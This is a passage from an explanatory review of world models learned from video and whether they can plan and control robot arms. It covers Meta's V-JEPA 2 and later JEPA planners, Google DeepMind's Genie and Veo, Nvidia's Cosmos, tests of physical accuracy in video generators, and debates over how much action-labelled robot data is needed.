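# World models learned from video, and whether they can plan and control robots

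## What a world model is and how a robot plans with one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually based on the action taken. Given a camera image of a table and a command to move a gripper five centimetres to the left, it outputs a description of the table after the move. It computes $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the action and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state. A robot can feed each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, producing a sequence called a rollout. It can then compare rollouts for several courses of action before carrying out any of them. The usual alternative is a policy, which maps camera images directly to a movement without this comparison.

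Engineers have long written such functions by hand for machines whose physics they know. Nobody can do that for an ordinary kitchen, so the function has to be learned from data. Robot data are scarce because somebody has to run a real arm for every hour recorded, but video of people and objects is nearly unlimited by comparison. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Meta's research laboratory FAIR and Yann LeCun all hold that a world model can be learned largely from such video, though they build their models differently. Sceptics answer that robots also need records of actions, a sense of touch, experience of their own, or language.

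Self-supervised learning makes the video usable without human labels, because the training targets come from the video itself. A program hides part of a clip, a network predicts the hidden part, and the program compares the prediction with the original. But web video contains no record of actions. A film of a hand lifting a cup does not include the forces in the fingers or the commands that would make a robot arm do the same. Recordings that store what the robot did at each frame are called action-labelled data.

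People who argue for learning from video may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that video training reduces the amount of robot data needed. A stronger claim is that video plus a little action-labelled data is enough for general control, meaning a robot that can handle new tasks in new places. The strongest is that video alone is enough. Evidence for the weakest claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the other two. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a good example of the difference.

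### Stage one: a million hours of video

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained in two stages. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA network predicts the representation of missing or future input rather than its pixels. A representation is a list of numbers that a network produces from an image or video, keeping some information and discarding the rest.

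The first stage used more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube, along with a million still images. A training step runs as follows. The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and drops some of them. An encoder, a network with up to a billion parameters, turns the remaining blocks into representations. A smaller network, the predictor, takes these together with markers for the positions of the dropped blocks, and outputs a guess at the representation of each dropped block. Meanwhile a second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, and its output for the dropped blocks serves as the target. Training minimises

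$$\left\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the full clip, $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta_y$ represents the position markers. The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, which the program computes only over the missing blocks.

The remaining symbols, $\mathrm{sg}$ and $\bar\theta$, guard against collapse, in which the network outputs the same list of numbers for every video. Because the network produces its own targets, its predictions would then match them perfectly, but the representation would be worthless. In V-JEPA 2, the weights $\bar\theta$ of the target encoder are a slowly moving average of the weights $\theta$ of the encoder in training, and the stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ prevents the training step from adjusting the targets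 to suit the predictions. A collapsed network would still get a perfect score under the formula, but these two measures keep training from reaching that solution. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit regularisation. Other JEPA models use an explicit penalty on representations that lack variety.

Predicting pixels cannot collapse, but it makes a network spend effort on details that no one could foresee. Assran and colleagues give the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A network that predicts representations can drop the grass and keep the path of a ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the change from predicting pixels to predicting representations as one from "generative" to "predictive" self-supervised learning. However, the formula does not guarantee that the encoder drops only information a robot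 can do without.

The encoder learned a good deal about motion. With its weights fixed and a small classifier added on top, it recognised 77.3% of the actions in Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of hands moving objects. On kitchen videos, it also predicted the next action, one second ahead, better than earlier systems built for that purpose. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time (averaged over the action classes), compared with 27.6% for the previous best system. At this point, V-JEPA 2 could fill gaps in a video but did not take actions as input, so a robot could not use it to compare the results of different movements.

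### Stage two: under 62 hours of robot data

For the second stage Assran and colleagues froze the encoder, set the old predictor aside and trained a new one with about 300 million parameters. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer Franka robot arms by remote control. After the team had thrown out every recording shorter than four seconds, less than 62 hours remained. (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, a later paper that shares several authors, put the training data at about 26 hours. Either figure is small.)

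Meta describes these recordings as "unlabeled", and the survey repeats the word, but it means only that Assran and colleagues used no rewards, task names or marks for success or the lack of it. The system didn't learn control from video alone, because the team also used the arm's own measurements. Each frame in Droid comes with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The team computed the action at each step by subtracting the seven numbers of one frame from those of the next, so the data did have the action labels needed for control.

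The new predictor takes the encoded frames so far, the arm's state and the action, and predicts the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. One part of its training loss compares each prediction with the encoding of the actual next frame. Another part runs the predictor for two steps on its own output, so that training exposes it to some of its own errors.

V-JEPA 2-AC learned what actions do entirely from robot recordings. The web video supplied the features in which its predictor represents predictions. The system is therefore relevant to the modest claim, and perhaps to the claim that a little action-labelled data is enough, but it cannot support the claim that video alone suffices. This is consistent with Meta's *INTRODUCING V-JEPA 2*, which describes a model that needs no "extensive robot data" but could still need some.

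### Planning towards a picture

To give the robot a task, the operator supplies a photograph of the finished state, for instance the gripper closed around a cup. The encoder turns this goal image into a representation $z_g$ and the current camera image into $z_k$. For any candidate sequence of actions $\hat{a}_{1:T}$, the predictor computes where the scene would end up, and the planner measures how far that is from the goal:

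$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \left\| P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \right\|_1$$

A plan is better when this number is lower. To find a low one, the planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws several hundred random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them all, keeps the best few, shifts and narrows the distribution to fit those, and draws again. After some rounds, it takes the centre of the distribution as its plan. The robot carries out only the first action, then the camera takes a new image and the search starts over. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control.

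A robot can tolerate moderate errors if it looks again and replans after each move. In one test, Assran and colleagues plotted the score across all sideways and forward movements for a task in which the correct movement was a shift of 0.1 along one axis. The score was lowest, and therefore best, at a shift of about 0.05, which was in the right direction but half the correct distance. In simple reaching tasks, the gripper ended up less than 4 cm from its target.

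In the tests for which the team gives planner settings, the search drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and took 16 seconds to compute a single action on one graphics card. Nvidia's Cosmos, a model that generates video, was far slower in the same loop. The search also looked only one action ahead, with each action limited to about 13 cm. Such a planner is greedy, meaning that it always picks the move that makes the scene look most like the goal image, and it fails when a task requires a detour. To put a cup on the far side of a table, for example, the arm must first go to the cup, which may not bring the scene any closer to the goal image.

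### Two laboratories, twenty trials

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories, neither of which appears in Droid, with no further training. This is what researchers mean by zero-shot. For comparison they ran Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a policy that outputs actions directly. Octo had already trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on all of Droid to copy the recorded actions. V-JEPA 2-AC had about 23,000 recordings, failed attempts among them. Each system had ten trials per task in each laboratory. The averages were:

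| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from twenty trials, so the difference on holding a box is a single trial and means nothing, but the gaps on the cup are too wide to be chance. The results are respectable support for the modest claim, since a system with a small fraction of Octo's robot data did better on nearly everything that involved touching an object. However, the comparison doesn't isolate what the web video contributed, because the systems also differ in how they choose actions: this one plans, while Octo copies demonstrated actions. Isolating the video's contribution would require training the same predictor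 on top of an encoder that had never seen the video.

The tasks were also easier than they sound. For pick-and-place, the operator supplied three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. By supplying these pictures, the operator had already done the part of the planning that a greedy search cannot do.

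V-JEPA 2-AC is also sensitive to camera position. It receives no information about where the camera is, so it has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, even though the arm's base is often out of view. The team manually tried camera positions until one worked, then used it for all experiments. Longer plans were also difficult because prediction errors accumulate over a rollout and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with its length.

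### Work of 2026 on these limits

Mur-Labadia and colleagues tried to improve V-JEPA 2's features, which were poor at showing where things are. They suspected the training loss, which scores only the hidden blocks and so left the network free to use its outputs for the visible blocks to store a general summary of the scene. When they scored the visible blocks too, a simple classifier's accuracy at outlining objects rose from 22.2 to 33.9 on a standard scale, but recognition of motion dropped from 72.8% to 62.5%. Applying the loss at several depths of the network reversed most of that drop. With more images and a 2-billion-parameter encoder as well, the error in judging depth fell from 0.682 to 0.307.

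This helped somewhat on the robot. In ten tasks with a cup, V-JEPA 2 grasped it 60% of the time. V-JEPA 2.1 reached 70% with the same planner settings and 80% when the planner looked eight steps ahead, which took 14 seconds per action instead of three. The 20-point gain the paper reports is therefore two more successful grasps out of ten. It may be more telling that looking further ahead helped at all, because it made the older model worse. Pick-and-place success stayed at 80%, still with the earlier task set-up. The remaining failures came from the gripper closing too soon or opening slightly in transit.

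Zholus and colleagues removed the intermediate pictures, so RoboJEPA (October 2026) plans towards a single image of the final state. It keeps the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and enlarges the predictor to as many as 8 billion parameters. On a real Franka arm, the largest model grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50% and completed pick-and-place in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is lower than the earlier 80%, but planning from one picture of the end is much harder than planning from three pictures along the way. The team also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a newer VLA than Octo, which takes instructions in words. It completed pick-and-place in 53% of attempts, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but grasped the object in only 5% and never lifted it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that verbs such as "lift" are too rare in Droid for a policy to learn them, whereas a planner that works from a picture does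 not need the verb.

When the predictors were trained on only two-step rollouts of their own predictions, larger models were often no better than small ones at reaching around an obstacle in simulation. After a final phase of training with ten-step rollouts, success rose steadily with computing power. No model succeeded at pushing an object to a target until training had used around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times what simple arm movements required.

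RoboJEPA trained on 6,692 hours of action-labelled recordings from 12 types of robot, more than a hundred times the robot data used for V-JEPA 2-AC. The encoder, the cameras and the size of the predictor also changed, so the experiment cannot show how much the extra data contributed. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that a little action-labelled data is enough. The team found that its models were close to the lowest error possible with the current data, and expects further progress to require more, and more varied, interaction data. RoboJEPA trained on many camera viewpoints and receives a label for each one (left, wrist and so on). Its real-robot tests used only one arrangement, with one camera to the left of the arm and another on the wrist, so they do not show how well it would cope with a badly placed camera.

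Another way to handle long tasks is to plan at several timescales. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each with its own representation and each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a coarse route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level, which issues movements. The program therefore generates the sub-goals that a person had to photograph for V-JEPA 2-AC. In a simulated maze with a four-legged walker, three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and used less computation. The upper levels kept the walker's position in the maze but dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. In a block-pushing task, the third level worsened performance, probably because the training episodes were too short for it to learn such long-range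 predictions.

Controlling a robot arm is very different from solving that maze, but there is some physical evidence for planning in layers. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that HWM, an earlier layered planner, raised pick-and-place success on a real Franka arm from 0% to 70%. They also report that the upper level in such planners tends to propose sub-goals that the lower level cannot reach. To fix this, they train the upper level to predict where the lower-level planner will actually end up, using only attempts the robot has carried out. Their method reached 50.7% success on LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated manipulation tasks, with a budget of about 10,000 practice episodes.

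*SLOT-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) questions how the planning formula measures distance. The formula compares two grids of numbers cell by cell. If the cup in the predicted scene does not overlap the cup in the goal image, the score hardly changes whether the two are ten centimetres apart or fifty, so it can't guide the search. Slot-JEPA groups the V-JEPA 2.1 features into a handful of object-like "slots", each with a mask marking its position, and scores a plan by how far the masks would have to move. This improved planning in six two-dimensional environments and four robot-arm tasks on a benchmark.

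H-JEPA has also been tested on real robot video, but not yet on a real robot. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Droid and scored its plans offline by how closely the planned gripper path followed the human operator's. At first it scored zero, no better than an arm that stays still. In Droid, the room, lighting and objects change between recordings but hardly at all within one, so the background is the easiest thing to predict. The encoder had kept the background and discarded the arm, even though the predictor received the actions as input. The model began to work only when the team added a loss that required it to recover each action from the representations immediately before and after it. The result shows that a model can get very good at predicting video while its encoder discards the robot arm. It does not show that every encoder needs action labels, because V-JEPA 2's encoder, which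 learned from masked web video and not from Droid, did not fail in this way.

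## World models that generate video

V-JEPA 2 predicts lists of numbers that nobody can watch. Google DeepMind and Nvidia build world models whose predictions come out as video, which a person can check by eye and an image-reading program can score. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, describe the usual design. An encoder $E$ compresses each frame $x_t$ into a latent $z_t = E(x_t)$. A generator then produces the next latent from the earlier ones and the actions so far:

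$$z_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid z_{1:t}, a_{1:t})$$

Finally, a decoder $D$ turns the new latent into pixels. The encoder and decoder form an autoencoder, which engineers usually train first, solely to reproduce its input frames, and then freeze.

Most "pixel" models, like JEPAs, predict in a compressed space, but theirs has to keep enough information to redraw the frame.

The two main kinds of generator are autoregressive models and diffusion models. An autoregressive model divides the latents into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to real latents. To make a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over a series of steps. Each step requires a full pass through the network, which makes diffusion slow.

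Both kinds can continue a clip without being given actions, but a world model in the full sense must also accept actions as input, such as a key press or a movement of the camera or gripper.

OpenAI applied the term more loosely in February 2024, when it described its video generator Sora in a report called *Video generation models as world simulators*. Sora was a diffusion model that made clips up to a minute long from a written prompt. OpenAI argued that enlarging such models was a promising route to general simulators of the physical world. It noted that objects often continued to exist while out of view and that a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, though nobody had programmed these abilities. It also conceded that Sora did not show a glass shattering correctly. Sora was no use for control because users could describe a scene but could not enter a robot's movements, so OpenAI's claim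 was about what the model had learned about the world.

### Genie and the unlimited curriculum

Google DeepMind's Genie models accept actions while they run. Google DeepMind (2024) showed that Genie 2 could start several times from the same frame and produce a different video for each set of player actions, which is what a planner needs. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced a successor that responds to actions in real time, generating 720p video at 24 frames a second. Genie 3 generates each frame from the prompt, the user's actions and the earlier frames, without building a three-dimensional map of the scene. The history it has to refer back to grows as the user moves around. Trees beside a building looked the same after they had left the view and come back. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this visual memory extends back about one minute.

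Genie 4 followed in October 2026, with sound and more realistic movement. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists "around a minute of continuous interaction" among the limitations, while the Genie 3 announcement gave a few minutes. These figures are hard to reconcile. They may measure different things (how long a session runs, how long objects stay in place), but they don't establish that the usable time has doubled. Google DeepMind also says objects drift more as a simulation gets longer.

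Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, now breaks the user's request into smaller events, monitors the scene as Genie 4 renders it, and adjusts the remaining steps when the user intervenes. If the events in a generated experiment happen in the right order, the reason may therefore be Gemini's plan rather than anything Genie 4 learned about cause and effect.

Researchers want to use these models to train agents. Google DeepMind calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities). Programs became very good at games by playing millions of rounds at no risk. A robot cannot practise like that in a real kitchen, and engineers cannot build a simulator by hand for every kitchen. A world model could generate the kitchens from written prompts. For this training to work,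 the generated kitchen has to respond correctly to the agent's actions, something has to judge whether the agent succeeded, and the skill has to carry over to a real kitchen.

The Genie announcements offer little evidence on any of this. Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D game worlds, inside Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. They showed recordings but no success rates. SIMA could send only navigation commands, and the announcement lists the narrow range of actions as a limitation. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind shows a robot task in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes each step to the simulation as a text caption. Given a caption such as "pick up the pipette", the generator has to make up the successful grasp itself, so the video doesn't show whether a robot controller's own finger movements would have worked.

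Whether skills learned in games will transfer to robots is uncertain for other reasons too. Julian Togelius, a games researcher, called the later SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on many games had failed. But he said, in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* objects that making convincing fake worlds is not the same as understanding the real one.

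*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap of Google DeepMind, reports measured results for a related system. An agent called Dreamer 4 was trained entirely inside a learned model of the game Minecraft, then tested in the real game. Finding diamonds there takes more than 20,000 key presses and mouse movements, and the agent succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. That rate is low, but the agent had never practised in the real game. Its world model had learned from recordings of Minecraft alone, so the result provides little evidence about worlds made from a prompt.

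Generated video has worked better for testing robots than for training them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo to take robot actions and used it to compare eight versions of a robot policy. More than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots showed that the simulator could predict which versions were better. Ranking policies is easier than training one because errors that affect all versions alike do not change the order, and because a policy in training can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

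### Cosmos and "physical AI"

Nvidia has built its models for robot and car makers to adapt. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives and acts in the real world, to follow chatbots. He says the obstacle is a shortage of robot data, and Nvidia proposes to use computing power to generate what is missing. Nvidia sells the chips this would require, so it has a commercial interest in this view, though the view could still be right.

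The first Cosmos models came out in January 2025 in diffusion and autoregressive versions. The diffusion model that Meta later tested had been trained on 20 million hours of video. In that form it did not accept actions as input, and developers who wanted to simulate their own robot had to train it further on recordings from that robot. A companion model, Cosmos Transfer, turned the output of a conventional simulator into realistic video, so one simulated drive could produce many videos with different conditions, such as rain or dusk. This is an easier task for the generator because the conventional simulator has already computed where everything goes.

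Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, combines a reasoning part with a generating part and includes action data in its training. With the first Cosmos, Nvidia left actions to be added later for a particular robot. Including them in the general model brings the company closer to the sceptics on this point.

### Whether generators learn physics

All these plans assume that a generator trained on enough video learns the physical laws behind it. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They made their clips with a simple simulator, so that they knew the true laws and controlled what the models saw. In the clips, balls rolled at constant speed, collided without losing energy or flew along a parabola. The team trained diffusion models of several sizes on up to three million clips. They then gave the models the opening frames of new clips and measured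 the speed of the balls in the frames the models generated.

The predictions were nearly perfect for sizes and speeds inside the training range, and they improved with more data. Errors were around ten times larger outside that range, and neither more data nor a bigger model fixed them. When the team left medium speeds out of the training data, a ball that began at medium speed tended to drift towards one of the speeds the model had seen. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, and colour counted for more than shape in determining similarity.

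One encouraging result was that, in scenes with several kinds of object, the models could handle new combinations when training had covered enough different ones. Raising the number of scene templates from 6 to 60 cut the share of videos that people judged physically wrong from 67% to 10%. This offers some support for training on web video, because a robot may seldom face anything truly out of distribution if the clips cover most of the elements of daily life. But the experiment tested small models on toy scenes, so it does not establish what happens at the scale of Veo or Cosmos.

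Physics-IQ, from *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), tests large video generators on real events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 small experiments, such as objects falling, liquids spreading and magnets attracting. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A generator receives the opening of a clip and must generate the next five seconds. The score reflects where, when and how much things move. A score of 100% means that the generated video matches the real one as well as the two real takes match each other.

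The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5% for physical accuracy. Sora scored 10%, although its clips were the hardest for a vision-language model to tell from real footage. Realistic looks were evidently a poor guide to physical accuracy, so demonstration videos for any newer model, including Genie 4, call for caution.

Scores have since risen considerably. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reached 62.6% in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) by having a generator produce many candidate videos and using V-JEPA 2 to select and steer towards those whose continuation it could predict well. Part of the earlier shortfall therefore came from how the videos were sampled, since the generator could produce a more accurate future but did not reliably do so on the first try. The method also uses a representation model to correct a pixel model, so the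 two approaches look less opposed than their advocates suggest. The score is still far below the agreement between two real takes.

Google DeepMind has made a broader claim for Veo 3, that it can solve visual tasks it wasn't trained for. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave it an image and an instruction, and treated the video it generated as its answer. To solve a maze, for example, Veo 3 had to animate a path from start to finish without crossing a wall. The team generated more than 18,000 videos across dozens of tasks, including finding the edges of objects and completing symmetrical patterns. With no training on mazes, Veo 3 solved 78% of small ones within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. The team compares the successive frames to the written steps of a language model's reasoning.

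With ten attempts, somebody has to pick out the correct video, which is easy for a maze and hard for a robot about to lift a glass. A language model also rewrites the prompts before Veo 3 receives them, so it could be solving some of the tasks itself. Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini alone could not reliably solve several of the tasks from the image, so the rewriting probably does not explain all of the results. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025), Guo, Chen and colleagues tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning and concluded that it was not yet reliable on its own. It did well at keeping a scene coherent over a short span, but badly at long chains of cause and effect and at strict geometry, both of which a robot planner would have to handle.

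### What it costs to plan in video

Meta's V-JEPA 2 team put a generator and a representation model through the same planning test. Assran and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter Cosmos diffusion model, trained it further on Droid and ran it in the planning loop that V-JEPA 2-AC used, on the same type of graphics card. These are the results from one of the two laboratories, with ten trials per task:

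| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions per round | 80 | 800 |
| Computing time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

Cosmos needs 72 minutes of computing to plan the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt, while V-JEPA 2-AC needs just under five. The gap is wider per candidate, where Cosmos takes 150 times as long. In ten rounds of search for each action, Cosmos evaluated 800 candidates in 240 seconds, or 0.3 seconds each, while V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated 8,000 in 16 seconds, or 0.002 seconds each.

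Meta was testing an early version of a competitor's product. Assran and colleagues did try to get good results from it, using Nvidia's official code for the extra training and changing three settings because the model otherwise learned poorly from Droid. They believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, which Nvidia had mentioned only as a future use. Nvidia's own engineers might have got better results. The search with Cosmos also covered a tenth as many candidates, which may explain some of its failures.

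The test also does not isolate the effect of generating pixels. The planner did not need finished images, because it compared the predicted scene with the goal in Cosmos's own latent space. It still needed a much larger network and repeated diffusion steps. The score measured distance in a space built for reconstructing frames, where a shadow may count as much as a finger.

Generators have become much faster since then, but even real-time speed can be too slow for planning. A model that runs in real time, as Genie 3 does, takes a quarter of a second to predict a quarter of a second ahead, the length of one V-JEPA 2-AC step. Trying 800 candidates one after another would take 200 seconds, hardly better than Cosmos, though running many copies in parallel would shorten this. Real-time speed is enough for a person exploring a world or an agent practising in it, since each needs only one future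 at a time. That may be why the Genie announcements cover training agents much more than planning.

A planner could also consider fewer candidates. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had theirs choose among just 12 complete arm movements in a simulated test where the robot had to put the right cube on the right picture. Their model predicts the future in the representation space of a network that matches videos with text, so it can score each movement against a written instruction and needs no goal photograph. It completed 87% of 288 tasks with instructions and pictures that were not in its training data. The team also had DreamDojo, a video world model, generate frames for each movement, then encoded those frames and scored them in the same way. Success fell to 17%. Picking a movement at random would succeed about 8% of the time.

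With only 12 candidates, speed can't explain that gap. The way the action enters the model mattered nearly as much as whether the model predicts pixels. Li and colleagues normally feed the action to their model as a drawing of the robot arm in its future positions. When they supplied the raw numbers through a learned encoder instead, success dropped to 24%, even though the model still predicted representations.

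### What a model can afford to forget

LeCun argues against predicting pixels because it makes a network model unpredictable detail, an argument that has changed somewhat with the technology. A network that must give one best guess for every pixel averages the possible futures and produces a blur. Diffusion models avoid the blur by generating one possible future in sharp detail. But they still have to generate details such as individual leaves, which takes training and computing time that would be more useful to a planner if it went toward predicting task-relevant objects, such as a cup the robot has to move.

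One argument for generating video is that nobody knows in advance which details a task will need. Scardecchia and Yang collect cases from models trained without any reconstruction. When researchers later trained decoders to redraw scenes from the latents, they found that some latents had lost background texture, which is fairly harmless, but others had lost the gripper's orientation during long rollouts or the arrangement of objects in front of a still background. H-JEPA's early encoder similarly kept the room but lost the robot arm. Generated video is also useful for training because researchers can use a vision-language model to check whether the robot succeeded and use the result as the reward. They can't do this with latents that no decoder can turn into an accurate picture.

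Scardecchia and Yang try to get both properties at once. They train the autoencoder on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}}$$

The first term penalises errors in redrawing the frame. The second rewards latents that change in a regular way over time, for instance so that the next latent is easy to predict from the current one and the action. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary autoencoder, and $\lambda = 1$ comes close to what LeCun recommends.

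A toy experiment shows why combining reconstruction with the temporal term could work. Each observation had 102 numbers, of which two followed the actions exactly and 100 were fresh noise at every step. Training on reconstruction alone gave latents that were as hard to predict as the raw observation. Training on the temporal term alone kept the two useful numbers and lost nearly everything else. With equal weights, the encoder reconstructed almost as well as the one trained on reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next latent was almost 50 times lower.

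For real video of a robot arm, the decoder was also given an earlier frame. It can copy the static background from that frame, which leaves more room in the latent for what has changed. Compared with the standard recipe at the same training budget, the resulting world models needed a fifth as many diffusion steps for the same quality. Errors fell by 15–24% over long rollouts and out of distribution. When a vision-language model judged robot policies from the generated videos, the correlation between its judgments and the policies' real success rose by up to 0.45.

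These improvements are in prediction and policy testing, and it is still unclear whether they make a planner better on a real arm. If the fivefold saving carried over in full, it would cut the four minutes per action in Meta's test to about 48 seconds. V-JEPA 2-AC needed about a third of that time to evaluate ten times as many candidates. A temporal loss based on predicting future pixels barely helped, while one based on predicting the next latent worked well. This supports LeCun's view, although the team still wants its model to generate video. Every version of the temporal loss the team tried also used the robot's recorded actions, so the method as it stands cannot use ordinary web video.

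## Where the knowledge of actions comes from

A camera records what happened, but a robot has to know what to do to make it happen. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, treat a video as a partial record of a hidden world. The world changes according to

$$w_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid w_t, a_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the full physical state and $a_t$ is an action. The camera delivers only a picture of $w_t$. The action is missing, and so is any part of the state that no camera can see, such as the pressure of a finger on a cup.

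Even in a robot's own logs, "action" can mean different things. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the command, the motion it would produce in empty space, and the motion the robot makes once it touches something. Suppose a controller commands a gripper to close completely on a cup. The fingers would meet in empty space, but here they stop at the sides of the cup while the motors keep pressing. A video would show the fingers stopping, but not the command to close completely or the continued pressing.

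The V-JEPA 2-AC team computed the actions in its 62 hours of robot data from measured gripper positions, so the predictor learned what follows a completed movement, with no record of how hard the arm pushed. Kim and colleagues instead replay each command in a simulator that contains only the robot, draw the resulting motion as images, and leave the video model to predict how the scene responds. On one simulated benchmark, a program correctly classified the generated videos as successes or failures 66% of the time. When the video model received the motion as a list of numbers, the figure was 49%, no better than guessing.

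### Recording robots at work

The most direct way to obtain actions is to have a person steer a robot by remote control while a computer logs every movement. VLAs learn mainly from such recordings, by imitation. In the notation of Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^*_{t:t+H} \mid h_t, c)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is what the robot has observed so far, $c$ is the instruction, and $a^*_{t:t+H}$ is the human operator's actions over the next $H$ steps. Training makes the policy $\pi_\theta$ more likely to take the same actions. The formula does not require the policy to predict the effects of its actions.

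Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described its VLA $\pi_0$ to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. A language model with a vision encoder reads the camera images and the instruction. It may write out intermediate steps, such as picking up the sponge, before a separate "action expert" produces continuous movements through a process similar to diffusion. The language model supplies knowledge of objects that the system doesn't have to learn from robot data.

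The recordings are expensive, and they reflect any handicap the operator worked under. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, notes that some remote-control rigs give the operator no sense of touch. The operator slows down to compensate, and the policy learns the slow pace. Policies can also learn behaviour that nobody set out to teach. Levine told Patel about a laundry robot that accidentally took two T-shirts from a bin, found the second one in its way and threw it back. His team had not collected data to teach this. He thinks the model had combined pieces of behaviour that appeared separately in its training data.

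In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine argues that simulation, human video and recordings from handheld grippers can supplement robot data but cannot replace it. These surrogates help only with behaviour that works both in the surrogate setting and on the real robot, and only where the model cannot tell the two settings apart. A stronger model is better at telling them apart, so fewer behaviours meet both conditions. Engineers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it needs to generalise.

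Levine gave Patel a second argument, about attention. A street scene contains pedestrians, cars and clouds, and a network could use all its capacity to model the clouds. Text is easier to learn from because the people who wrote it have already reduced the world to what matters to them. A robot's task provides a similar filter. Levine compares learning from video alone to watching a year of assorted sports before learning that you will be playing tennis. You would have watched differently if you had known from the start.

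One reader of the essay replied that tennis players build most of their skill through drills, which are themselves surrogates, so the question is how much real experience a learner needs. Levine doesn't claim to know. He told Patel that his company's robot data were one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used for multimodal models, and that the more useful target is enough data for robots to do paid work and collect more data as they go. He isn't neutral, since his company's business is built on robot data. But others can test his view, because if he is right, human video should become more useful once a model has learned from plenty of robot experience.

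### Guessing the actions in ordinary video

If the actions are missing, a network might infer them. Google DeepMind's first Genie (2024) did this with about 30,000 hours of video from two-dimensional platform games, none of it with a record of the buttons pressed. One network looked at the frames up to time $t$ and at the next frame, and compressed the change into a code, called a latent action. Another had to rebuild the next frame from the earlier frames and the code:

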